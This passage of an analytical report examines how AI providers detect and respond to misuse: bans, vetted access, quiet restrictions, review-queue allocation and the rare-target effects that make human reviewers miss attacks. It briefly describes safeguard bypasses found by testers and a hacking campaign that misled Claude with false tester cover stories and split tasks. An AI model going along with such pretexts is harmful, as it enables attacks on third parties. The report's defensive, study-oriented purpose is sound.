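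A ban also prevents less harm when the model is better at refusing harmful requests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If harm were proportional to the number of requests that got through, this improvement would cut the harm left for a ban to prevent by almost 80% and raise the threshold for a ban about fivefold. The real change is probably smaller, because a determined attacker can keep trying.

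### Responses short of a ban at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies already use graded responses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for vetted access, and loss of access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. It suspends or bans accounts when the concern is greater. The thresholds vary between products, and OpenAI has not published them.

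Some restrictions apply to everyone. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Because they also block harmless work, OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Wrongly blocking a prompt then does less harm, so OpenAI can block on weaker evidence. Attackers can retry too, but they get help from a weaker model.

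Other restrictions depend on the user. For example, GPT-6 Astra applies stricter refusals to people flagged as high-risk. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

OpenAI describes a slower process for businesses that build on its models, introduced with GPT-5. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. A week's notice makes sense for a company with thousands of customers, because it gives the company time to look for a customer who may be responsible. If the organisation itself is malicious, it has a week to finish or move elsewhere, so the errors and other safeguards have to limit the damage until then.

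OpenAI can also act against one customer of such a business. It may first delay that person's answers until extra checks finish, which means only a short wait for a harmless user. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the person's safety identifier from its models. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so blocking needs an especially high threshold. A provider that can reverse its mistakes quickly can act on weaker evidence.

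Anthropic also sends warnings, which for businesses using its API (the interface through which software calls the model) depend on the level of violations across the whole account. It can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity while its members' own accounts stay in good standing. People banned from its consumer plans under the Usage Policy can still log in to delete their accounts and export data. Keeping their data makes a wrong ban less harmful to them, although the violation may limit what they can export.

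In October 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If ChatGPT ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Ending one chat is a mild response, so its threshold can be fairly low. A pause needs more care because several endings may share one harmless cause, as with the novelist's repeated flags.

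The same announcement included limits that do not depend on judging the user's intent. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and teenagers will not get practical information about weapons and security systems even if their questions look harmless. Such limits treat users more equally, and attackers cannot avoid them by hiding their intent, but they also restrict every historian or journalist with a good reason to ask.

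ChatGPT will also share less information that could be misused with users whose recent chats show warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define these warning signs or publish how many chats it had ended or accounts it had paused. Without such figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the thresholds are reasonable.

### Vetted access and identity checks

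Stricter rules for everyone do the most harm to people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Vetted access lets them continue that work by placing fewer restrictions on users who prove who they are and why they need a capability. The provider can then set lower thresholds for everyone else with less harm to honest specialists.

OpenAI has a cybersecurity programme called Daybreak and reviews each request based on the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes two levels. Most businesses should start with Daybreak Blue, which is for defending their own systems, while Daybreak Red covers more advanced authorised work and needs separate approval. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and denies them the most dangerous kinds of help.

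Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential protected by a physical device. The passkey makes it harder to steal a vetted account, which is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Members who do not meet the requirement return to standard access and can still use ChatGPT.

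Identity checks can cause problems even for people who pass them. OpenAI apologised after its own error disrupted access to Daybreak and forced some users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Other people have no suitable identity document or do not want to give one to an AI company.

For this reason, a failed identity check is weak evidence of danger. Suppose the fictional service asked for identification from all 100,090 accounts that its first stage flagged, and 80% of the harmless users and 20% of the dangerous ones passed. About 20,000 harmless users and 72 dangerous ones would fail, so a failed check would raise the chance that a user is dangerous from 0.09% to 0.36%. Under the invented values above, that would justify a pause and an investigation but not a ban. Returning people to standard access is a sensible response when they fail a check they chose to take.

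Passing the check doesn't prove that a user is safe either, since 18 dangerous users would have passed, perhaps with stolen or borrowed documents. But the check makes it harder to return after a ban, because an attacker needs a new identity as well as a new email address.

### Quiet restrictions and continued observation

A ban shows attackers that the provider has detected them, and many will come back with a new account. Suppose a banned attacker returns after three days, and the provider takes 30 days to recognise and ban each new account. The attacker is then active for 30 of every 33 days, or 91% of the time. Leaving the first account open and making the model refuse half of the harmful requests would stop half of the harm instead of 9%, as long as the attacker did not notice and leave. If the provider could recognise the returning attacker within three days, bans would stop half of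 the harm too. Providers should therefore rely more on bans if they are good at linking new accounts to banned attackers.

Continued observation can also reveal the attacker's other accounts, associates and intended victims. This is especially useful against a network that replaces each banned account, because the provider can map the whole network before closing all its accounts at once. The urologist in the 2019 guide similarly watches patients below the threshold carefully and may do a biopsy later.

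Continuing to watch a suspected attacker is dangerous if the model is still giving them useful help. In every round of testing that OpenAI described, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, bypassed GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards using methods that worked across many different requests. Developing these methods often took only hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it learned of before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A provider therefore cannot assume that its restrictions on an attacker will hold. When someone appears close to an attack or has already obtained most of what they need, the provider should cut off access at once and preserve the evidence.

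Secrecy is also unfair to users the provider wrongly suspects. They get worse service without knowing why, so they cannot correct the error or apply for vetted access. Quietly giving them wrong answers would be worse, because a nurse or an engineer might act on one. The model should refuse requests openly, even when the provider does not tell the user that their account is under suspicion.

Quiet restrictions make the most sense for a small number of suspected serious attackers who could benefit from a notice. For fraud or spam, the provider usually loses little by telling users what it has restricted and how to get it back. When the provider imposes a quiet restriction, it should set an end date, perhaps 30 days later, and have a second person decide by then whether to ban the user, tell the user about the restriction or lift it.

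## Dividing review time between common and rare violations

Several of the responses in the previous section, such as a pause while staff investigate, need a person to read the account. Software can scan all 100 million of the fictional service's accounts every month. Suppose staff can review only 2,000 of them, at half an hour each. That takes 1,000 hours a month, or about six people working full time.

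### What one review is worth

The value of a review is the harm it prevents beyond what software would have prevented alone. Suppose software may ban a group of accounts only if at least half of the bans would be correct. It then bans all 999,000 accounts flagged for low-harm violations, and reviewing one of them helps only if the user is among the 10% banned by mistake. Software bans none of the accounts flagged as dangerous, because fewer than half of those bans would be correct, so reviewing one of them may stop an attacker.

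Much real misuse falls between spam and mass attacks in severity, so the example also includes a queue of 5,000 accounts flagged for scams. Only 40% of these flags are correct, which is too few for automatic bans. The table reuses the earlier invented harm values, in which missing a low-harm violator is as harmful as 0.5 wrong bans, missing a scammer as harmful as 10, and missing a dangerous user as harmful as 1,000.

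| Queue | Accounts | Correct flags | Harm averted per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspected dangerous after both stages of the cascade | 1,072 | 6.7% | 67 |
| Suspected scams | 5,000 | 40% | 4 |
| Flagged as dangerous, then cleared by the second stage | 99,018 | 0.02% | 0.18 |
| Banned by software for low-harm violations | 999,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Everyone else | about 99 million | none flagged | 0.0006 |

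These values assume that accounts keep full access while they wait, and that reviewers never make mistakes.

To avert the most harm, the service should divide review time so that the last hour spent on each queue averts the same expected harm (the rule of equal marginal returns). If the last hour on one queue averts 30 units of harm and the last hour on another averts 10, moving an hour from the second to the first averts about 20 more. The gain shrinks with each hour moved, because reviewers start with the most suspicious accounts and work down. Moving time stops helping once the last hours avert equal harm, or once the queue receiving time has no accounts left to review. A queue gets no time if even its best hour would avert less harm than those equal last hours.

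The rule compares how much harm each queue averts per hour of review. Suppose the 572 least suspicious accounts in the top queue each have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. Reviewing one takes half an hour and averts an average of 12 units of harm, or 24 an hour. If a reviewer could settle a scam case in ten minutes instead of thirty, the scam queue would also avert 24 units an hour, and the service could move time between the queues in either direction without averting less harm.

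The team is too small if its last hour of review is worth more than a reviewer's hourly wage. At half an hour per scam, that hour is worth 8 units, or $800 if a wrong ban does $100 of harm, as assumed earlier. This is far more than the wage, so the service should hire more reviewers. It may not, because scam victims bear most of the harm while the service pays the wages.

### Three ways to order the same work

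With a single queue for all flags, the order in which reviewers take them makes an enormous difference:

| Order of 2,000 reviews | Dangerous users found | Scammers found | Low-harm violators found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First come, first served | 0.14 | 4 | 1,790 |
| Most confident flags first | 0 | 0 | nearly 2,000 |
| Highest expected harm first | 72 | 371 | 0 |

If the team reviewed flags in the order they arrived, it would find one dangerous user about every seven months. Starting with the highest-confidence flags would be even worse, because those need human review least. If the team ordered flags by expected harm, reviewers would check all 1,072 suspected dangerous accounts and then 928 suspected scams.

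This review order does not depend much on the guess that missing a dangerous user is as bad as 1,000 wrong bans. Even if the true figure were 60, suspected dangerous accounts would still, on average, be reviewed before scams.

Police searches can fall far short of this ideal. According to *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, whether officers frisked someone depended only slightly on the risk that the person was armed, and they frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people. They could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks if they had frisked only people likely to be armed.

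Volume targets encourage reviewers to spend too much time on low-harm violations. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes to check each suspected low-harm violation, and so closes 12 cases an hour, about 11 of which end in bans. An hour on suspected dangerous accounts closes two cases and produces 0.13 bans on average. A manager who counts bans would rate the low-harm work about 80 times as productive. Counting closed cases is a little less misleading, since it would rate that work six times as productive, but it also rewards staff for dismissing hard cases quickly.

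### Press's square-root rule

Airport security has to divide searches among travellers who pose different risks. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) calculates how often guards should search each person if one member of a large population is an attacker.

Suppose person i has a probability pᵢ of being the attacker, and each search falls on that person with probability qᵢ. The guards keep no record of whom they have searched. If person i is the attacker, they need 1/qᵢ searches on average to find him. Averaged over everyone who might be the attacker, the expected number is:

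expected searches = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

A small increase in qᵢ reduces this sum at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ². The sum is smallest when this rate is the same for everyone, so qᵢ must be proportional to the square root of pᵢ. A person with 10,000 times another person's risk should therefore be searched 100 times as often.

Searching people in direct proportion to risk is much less efficient. Each term pᵢ/qᵢ then equals 1, so the sum is n, the size of the population, the same as if guards chose people at random. Guards waste effort repeatedly searching the same high-risk but innocent people, according to the abstract quoted in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010).

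An AI provider can usually avoid that waste because it can record which accounts it has reviewed. Press also considered this case, and the best plan is then to check each person once, starting with the riskiest. Here is how many checks the fictional service would need, on average, to reach a randomly chosen one of its 100 dangerous accounts:

| Method | Average checks |
|---|---:|
| At random, or in proportion to risk, without records | 100 million |
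| By the square-root rule, without records | 11 million |
| Once each, in order of risk | 5 million |

The square-root rule would also find far fewer dangerous users, about one a month instead of 72, because it would assign about 1,900 of the 2,000 monthly reviews to accounts that no detector had flagged and only about 17 to the 1,072 suspected dangerous ones. Press minimised the average time to find a single attacker, which depends mostly on the cases where the attacker is well hidden. A provider with many attackers and few reviewers should first catch the attackers who are easier to find.

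The rule matters more when review records stop being useful. A user whom reviewers cleared in March may begin planning an attack in June, or a thief may take over the account. If the provider deletes its review notes for privacy, or the user opens a new account, the provider has no earlier findings to use. In these cases it needs to repeat its checks, and it should check riskier users more often, but less than in proportion to their risk.

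Reviewers may also fail to recognise an attacker. If they recognise attacker i with probability sᵢ at each check, the best rate of checking is proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ. For example, if a careful attacker and a careless one are equally likely, but reviewers recognise the careful one only a quarter as often, accounts that fit the careful type should get twice as many checks. Press describes the usual mistake as searching only where attackers are easy to recognise. However, repeated checks help only if they are independent, and a reviewer who believed a cover story once will probably believe it again.

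### Setting aside some reviews for random accounts

Ordering reviews by expected harm has a serious weakness because it depends on the detector's scores. If the detector gives low scores to accounts using a new kind of attack, reviewers never open them. Reviewers' decisions often become training data, so later versions of the detector may not learn to catch the attack either.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means using some reviews on accounts that the current scores would never select. Suppose the fictional service uses 200 of its 2,000 reviews for accounts drawn at random. Each month's sample has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including a dangerous account, so it is useless for finding the 100 attackers. It is much better at revealing common problems that nobody has noticed. A new abuse that affects 1 in 1,000 accounts has an 18% chance of appearing in one month's sample and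 a 91% chance of appearing within a year.

The 200 random reviews would otherwise have gone to suspected scams and averted about 800 units of harm. An undetected type of abuse committed by 1 in 1,000 accounts would involve 100,000 users. If each did as much harm as a spammer, the total would be 50,000 units a month, more than 60 times the harm the scam reviews would have averted. Random reviews are therefore worthwhile unless the service is very confident that it isn't missing abuse of this kind.

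For rare attacks, exploration needs to be less random. Reviewers can sample accounts that the second stage narrowly cleared, accounts on which two detectors give conflicting results, or groups of conversations that fit no known pattern. These samples are biased, so the provider should keep them separate from those it uses to estimate base rates. This review also involves reading the conversations of mostly harmless people. Reviewers could reduce the intrusion by starting with a machine-written summary and opening the full text only when something looks wrong.

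### Does policing minor violations prevent serious ones?

A provider could defend spending more time on minor violations by arguing that this prevents serious ones. The best-known version of the argument is the "broken windows" theory of crime. According to this theory, visible disorder, such as graffiti or public drinking, frightens residents into staying indoors, so fewer people watch the street and serious offenders move in.

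Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, combined 54 tests of policing aimed at disorder and reported a 26% reduction in crime. That figure means crime was 26% higher without the policing than with it, so the fall measured in the ordinary way is about 21%. The 11 tests that were randomised trials showed a fall of about 19%. Crime also fell in neighbouring areas, which is evidence that offenders did not simply move.

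The benefit depended heavily on what the police did. Projects that worked with residents and other agencies to fix the conditions behind local problems cut crime by about 25%. Aggressive enforcement, with more arrests, summonses and street stops, cut it by about 9%, with an uncertainty range from an 8% rise to a 23% fall. That result is consistent with a modest benefit, but it is weak evidence for mass penalties. Braga and colleagues also cite studies that link the aggressive approach in New York to racial disparities and police misconduct.

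The theory fits AI services badly in any case, because users do not see each other's conversations. A would-be bomber cannot see a spammer's prompts and conclude that nobody is in charge. The theory might work where users do meet, such as forums that trade jailbreaks or markets that resell accounts. The closest equivalent to successful disorder policing there would be to change the conditions, for instance by making bulk registration harder, instead of banning more people.

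#### Minor violations as a warning sign

Policing minor violations could still help if the same people committed both kinds. Guru and colleagues provide some evidence from the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Common techniques, such as targeted phishing, were about equally frequent among the highest- and lowest-risk users. The strongest marker of high risk was lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others in the same network. Only 54 users asked for help with it, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

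All 832 users had already broken the rules on hacking, so this evidence cannot show whether a spammer is more likely than an ordinary user to attempt an intrusion. The score also gives extra weight to techniques such as lateral movement, so part of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated.

Even a strong link would not justify reviewing minor violators one by one. Suppose low-harm violators at the fictional service were ten times as likely as other users to be dangerous. About nine of the 100 dangerous users would be among the million violators, and reviewers would have to open more than 100,000 accounts to find each one. It would make more sense to let a past violation raise the account score, in this example by 1 on the logarithmic scale.

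### Focused deterrence

Focused deterrence is a form of policing that concentrates on the few people or gangs responsible for much of a city's serious crime. Police and community members meet them in person, tell them exactly which acts will bring a response, and offer help with jobs, housing or drug treatment. If the violence continues, the authorities act against the whole group.

*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) reviewed 50 evaluations and found a 23% reduction in crime overall and a 16% reduction in the nine randomised trials. Earlier research also found smaller effects when the methods were stricter. For example, one evaluation linked Boston's 1990s programme to a 63% fall in youth homicides. A better-controlled study of the programme's revival found a 31% fall in shootings involving the targeted gangs (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019, *Focused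 deterrence strategies effects on crime*).

These results support concentrating on a small number of serious offenders, but the method would be hard for AI providers to copy. It works partly by persuading offenders that they are certain to be punished, which requires the authorities to know who they are. Providers often know only a user's email address and payment card. A ban is also a far weaker threat than prison. The easiest part to copy may be acting against the whole group, by closing all of a network's accounts together.

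### Investigations that start from a few accounts

Automated bans and investigations produce very different results. The 11.4 million bans in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) came from six months of mostly anonymous enforcement. An investigation may close only a handful of accounts, but it can identify victims and reveal how an operation works.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign that later received the maximum risk score of 100. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Its software split each attack into small tasks, such as testing a password, that looked legitimate in isolation. The operators told Claude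 they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, peaking at several operations a second.

Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to warn of autonomous attacks earlier, though all this work would add little to a count of bans.

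OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another case in which a few linked accounts led to a larger operation. People very likely in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, reached it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They had it write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body with an address in Israel. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site also carried a "sovereignty" index flattering to Russia.

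Most of this could not be seen from the accounts alone, because the website's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have closed the accounts under a rule against use from unsupported countries without anyone learning about the institute. The public benefit was probably modest, because most of the posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

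Equal marginal returns can help a service decide how much investigating to do. Suppose an investigation at the fictional service takes five people ten working days, or 400 hours. In that time, they could have reviewed 800 suspected scams and averted 3,200 units of harm. The investigation is therefore worthwhile if it averts at least that much harm, which is equivalent to removing a little over three additional dangerous users. Stopping a campaign against 30 organisations would probably avert enough. A second investigation in the same month would displace 672 reviews of suspected dangerous accounts, leaving at least eight dangerous users unreviewed, so it would need to avert much more harm.

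This comparison probably undervalues investigations, because their findings can improve detection for years. But it also relies on cases that companies chose to publish. Investigations that took weeks and found nothing would lower the average return, and a provider should include them when it sets the budget.

### When a new account is easy to open

Bans deter people only when losing an account costs them something. If a replacement costs $5, a spammer who earns $3 from each account before it is banned will give up, but the expense will matter little to a ransomware gang hoping for $100,000. Bans are therefore likely to deter bulk, low-profit abuse more than serious attacks. Raising the price of a new account, through identity checks or limits on payment cards, has the same uneven effect.

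A serious operation may also move part of its work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other AI models. The report found the operation's activity consistent with what OpenAI had described a year before. The operation had little apparent success, as its main account on X had only 172 followers.

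Banning a serious attacker helps mainly by delaying them and making them lose work, rather than by making them fear another ban. This strengthens the case for having investigators spend time linking accounts, since a new account then gives the attacker less of a fresh start.

### The case for putting common violations first

One objection to this focus on rare attackers is that small harms add up. With the invented values for the fictional service, a million low-harm violators do 500,000 units of damage a month if nobody stops them, while 100 dangerous users do 100,000. The common violations would do more total damage even if each were only a quarter as harmful as assumed.

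Scams are a stronger example than spam because their victims are real and identifiable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia, using hand-written ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot. Estimates of the harm from a future biological attack, by contrast, depend on guesses about who might attempt one and whether they would succeed.

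Software can already handle most of the spam, so another hour of a reviewer's time there averts little harm, however much total damage spam does. Total damage matters much more in deciding how engineers spend their time. If they raised the low-harm detector's recall from 90% to 91% without adding false flags, the service would catch 10,000 more violators a month. That would avert 5,000 units of harm, as much as stopping five dangerous users. It might also be easier, since engineers have hundreds of thousands of spam accounts to learn from and very few attackers.

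Common types of violation can also cause severe harm. In Anthropic's September 2026 cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group, committed ordinary profit-seeking crime on an enormous scale. One breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Others gained access to an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. A provider that sorted its review queues only by type of violation might have placed these users with petty fraudsters, so providers should also estimate how many victims each user could reach.

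Past damage is a poor guide to dividing review time between common and rare violations. Spam draws complaints every day, but a provider may never have seen a biological attack, so a review schedule based on recorded losses would set aside no time for that risk. A provider can avoid this by reserving some review time for each type of severe harm, then dividing the rest in proportion to expected harm. The reserved time should be small enough that reviewers don't spend it on flags that are very unlikely to be real violations while probable scams go unread.

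## How human reviewers perform when nearly every case is harmless

A human reviewer is the last detector in the cascade, with a recall and a false positive rate that depend partly on how rare dangerous accounts are in the queue. This report has so far valued reviews on the assumption that a reviewer who opens a dangerous account will recognise it, which is not always true in practice.

After two automated stages, the fictional service has 1,072 suspected dangerous accounts, 72 of which are dangerous. If reviewers recognise 93% of those 72, the service finds 67. If they recognise 70%, it finds 50, and the whole system's recall falls from 72% before human review to 50% after it. Both recognition rates come from the best-known experiment on how people search for rare things.

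### Missing what is rare

In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

Professionals also miss more threats and cancers when these are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags. They were better at finding threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. In a study of breast screening, researchers slipped one or two test cases a week into a clinic's normal work for nine months. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these cases, while a comparison group that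 read the same 100 cases in one sitting missed 12%.

Reviewers may miss a much larger share of dangerous accounts when those accounts are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the fictional service, 0.09% of the accounts flagged by the first stage are dangerous, compared with 6.7% of those left after the second. The second stage therefore saves reviewers time and probably also makes them more likely to notice an attacker.

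*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. More training in what an attack looks like may therefore help less than changing what reviewers expect to find. The average shift in people's threshold for reporting a target was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated it.

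Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argue that many of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for tools among everyday objects. When the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 2%, the share of tools missed rose from 10% to 31%. Among people who could correct their previous answer, it rose only from 4% to 10%, which could have been chance. Answers took less than three seconds on average, so many people had probably seen the tool just after pressing the wrong key.

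A reviewer who spends half an hour on an account is unlikely to make that kind of slip. But radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic. Another possible cause is wandering attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses in a study of 60 people to it, and a reviewer's mind could easily wander while reading a long history of someone's office correspondence. None of these experiments involved reading conversations, so a provider should treat the 30% miss rate as a warning and measure its own reviewers' rate.

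### Seeing severe cases in mild ones

People can also start to see harm in harmless cases when harmful ones become rare. In experiments that Levari and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018, people judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call purplish dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical, and warning people or paying them to resist did not stop it. A reviewer who has not seen a real attack plan for months might start to count angry rants and gruesome short stories as attack plans.

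Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback largely determines which mistake people make. They repeated the dot task with and without telling people whether each answer was right. Once blue dots became rare, people with feedback called fewer dots blue, and people without it called more dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become stricter about what they call blue.

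The widening is less consistent in more realistic tasks. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the bias towards "absent" but did not reliably create a bias towards "present". Widening is probably a bigger risk for vague categories, such as "threatening", than for clearly defined ones, such as a gun in a bag.

AI providers' reviewers are likely to get one-sided feedback, because a user banned by mistake can appeal, but an attacker cleared by mistake will not report the error. Reviewers who hear only about successful appeals will probably become too reluctant to find violations, while those who get no feedback are more likely to broaden what they count as a violation.

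Missing a dangerous user and banning a harmless one do very different amounts of harm. Suppose strict reviewers at the fictional service recognise 70% of the dangerous accounts in their queue and wrongly confirm 0.5% of the others. They find 50 dangerous users and ban five harmless ones. Reviewers with a wider definition might recognise 90% and wrongly confirm 5%, so they would find 65 dangerous users and ban 50 harmless ones. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong bans, the wider definition is clearly better, and more than half the bans are still correct. For spam, where the example treats a wrong ban as twice as harmful as a miss, widening the definition in the same way could easily do more harm than good. A wider definition is also dangerous when it leads reviewers to put a real violation in the wrong category, because a reviewer who mistakes a petty scammer for a would-be attacker may start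 an unwarranted investigation.

### Alert fatigue in security teams

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 practitioners in security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's network for attacks. The practitioners described enormous numbers of false alarms, the problem that worried Axelsson. On closer questioning, many of these alarms turned out to be "benign triggers", where the software had correctly detected an activity that was legitimate in that organisation.

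An AI provider's detector may flag authorised testers because they really are writing attack code. Raising its threshold enough to spare them would also let some criminals through. Showing the reviewer that the user belongs to a vetted access programme would be better, and might settle the case in a minute. Alahmadi and colleagues relied on practitioners' accounts, which are good evidence of why alarms are tiresome but cannot show how many attacks tired analysts miss.

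### Inserting known test cases

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Managers track each screener's results, and a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

Such tests can also improve detection directly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In the study of new airport screeners, one such burst improved performance in the low-prevalence session that followed.

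Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the test cases out instead in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 test displays helped students find a larger share of the real targets without more false alarms. Scattering the tests worked about as well as grouping them. A further experiment suggested that tests work mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback alone.

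That result suggests adding enough test cases to change what reviewers expect. To raise the share of dangerous accounts in its top queue from 6.7% to 20%, the fictional service would need 178 test accounts a month. Reviewing them would take 89 hours and displace 178 reviews of suspected scams, which would have averted about 700 units of harm. If the tests raised reviewers' recall from 70% to 80%, the service would find about seven more dangerous users, averting 7,000 units of harm. The tests should continue all year, because *detecting rare targets*, a guide from the security research centre CREST, reports that people are influenced more by long experience of how often targets appear than by recent cases.

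Test cases would also measure reviewers' recall, the share of dangerous accounts they recognise. The service could not otherwise learn this figure, and its upper estimates of the number of dangerous accounts depend on it. With 178 tests a month, a measured recall of 70% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, at least for the kinds of attack in the tests.

The benefit of test cases may not extend to kinds of attack they don't include. Becker and colleagues also had people search for two letters, T and O, while varying how often each appeared in the tests. People got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the tests. Guns look much the same from year to year, but attackers change their methods, so old test cases could train reviewers to look for outdated attacks. The provider should keep adding cases from new investigations. It should also include harmless accounts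 that look dangerous, such as the thriller writer's, because otherwise reviewers could pass every test by banning everyone.

Convincing tests are harder to make for account reviewers than for baggage screeners. A test account needs months of believable conversations, payments and logins, because reviewers who can tell it is fake will learn only to recognize tests, not real misuse. The system also has to tell reviewers that the account is a test before anyone contacts the police.

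#### OpenAI's enforcement test

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It had hired red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, to try to get help with biological weapons. OpenAI sent two days of their traffic through its normal enforcement process. The accounts of every red-teamer active in those two days reached the queue for high-risk human review, where staff reviewed and banned them.

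This is useful evidence because, unlike separate tests of classifiers, it covers the whole process from automated scan to ban. But OpenAI did not publish how many accounts were involved or how long the bans took. One of its red-teaming campaigns had 16 participants. Even if all 16 had been active and caught, the process could still miss about one attacker in six. The red-teamers also pushed hard for forbidden content, whereas a patient attacker might spread the same questions over months.

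The published result also leaves out wrong bans, and it does not show how reviewers perform after weeks of harmless cases. A provider could test that performance by copying the breast-screening study and adding one or two red-team accounts a week to the ordinary queue for nine months, without telling reviewers.

### A second reader for the riskiest cases

Another remedy is double reading, in which two people judge the same case. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory search experiment in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than double reading.

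The fictional service can't read all 1,072 suspected dangerous accounts twice, because that would take more than its 2,000 monthly reviews. It could give a second reading to the 500 most suspicious, which contain about 65 dangerous users. If the first reader misses 30% of them, about 20 remain. A second reader with the same recall and independent judgement would find 14 of those 20, but one who tends to believe the same cover stories might find only seven. Finding even seven would prevent 7,000 units of harm, compared with about 2,000 for the scam reviews displaced. To keep the judgements as independent as possible, the second reader should not see the first one's decision.

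#### The MASAI trial

A large Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could choose which cases get a second reader. More than 100,000 women having routine mammograms were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, and the radiologists could see the score. Hernström and colleagues published the detection and workload results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026:

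| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
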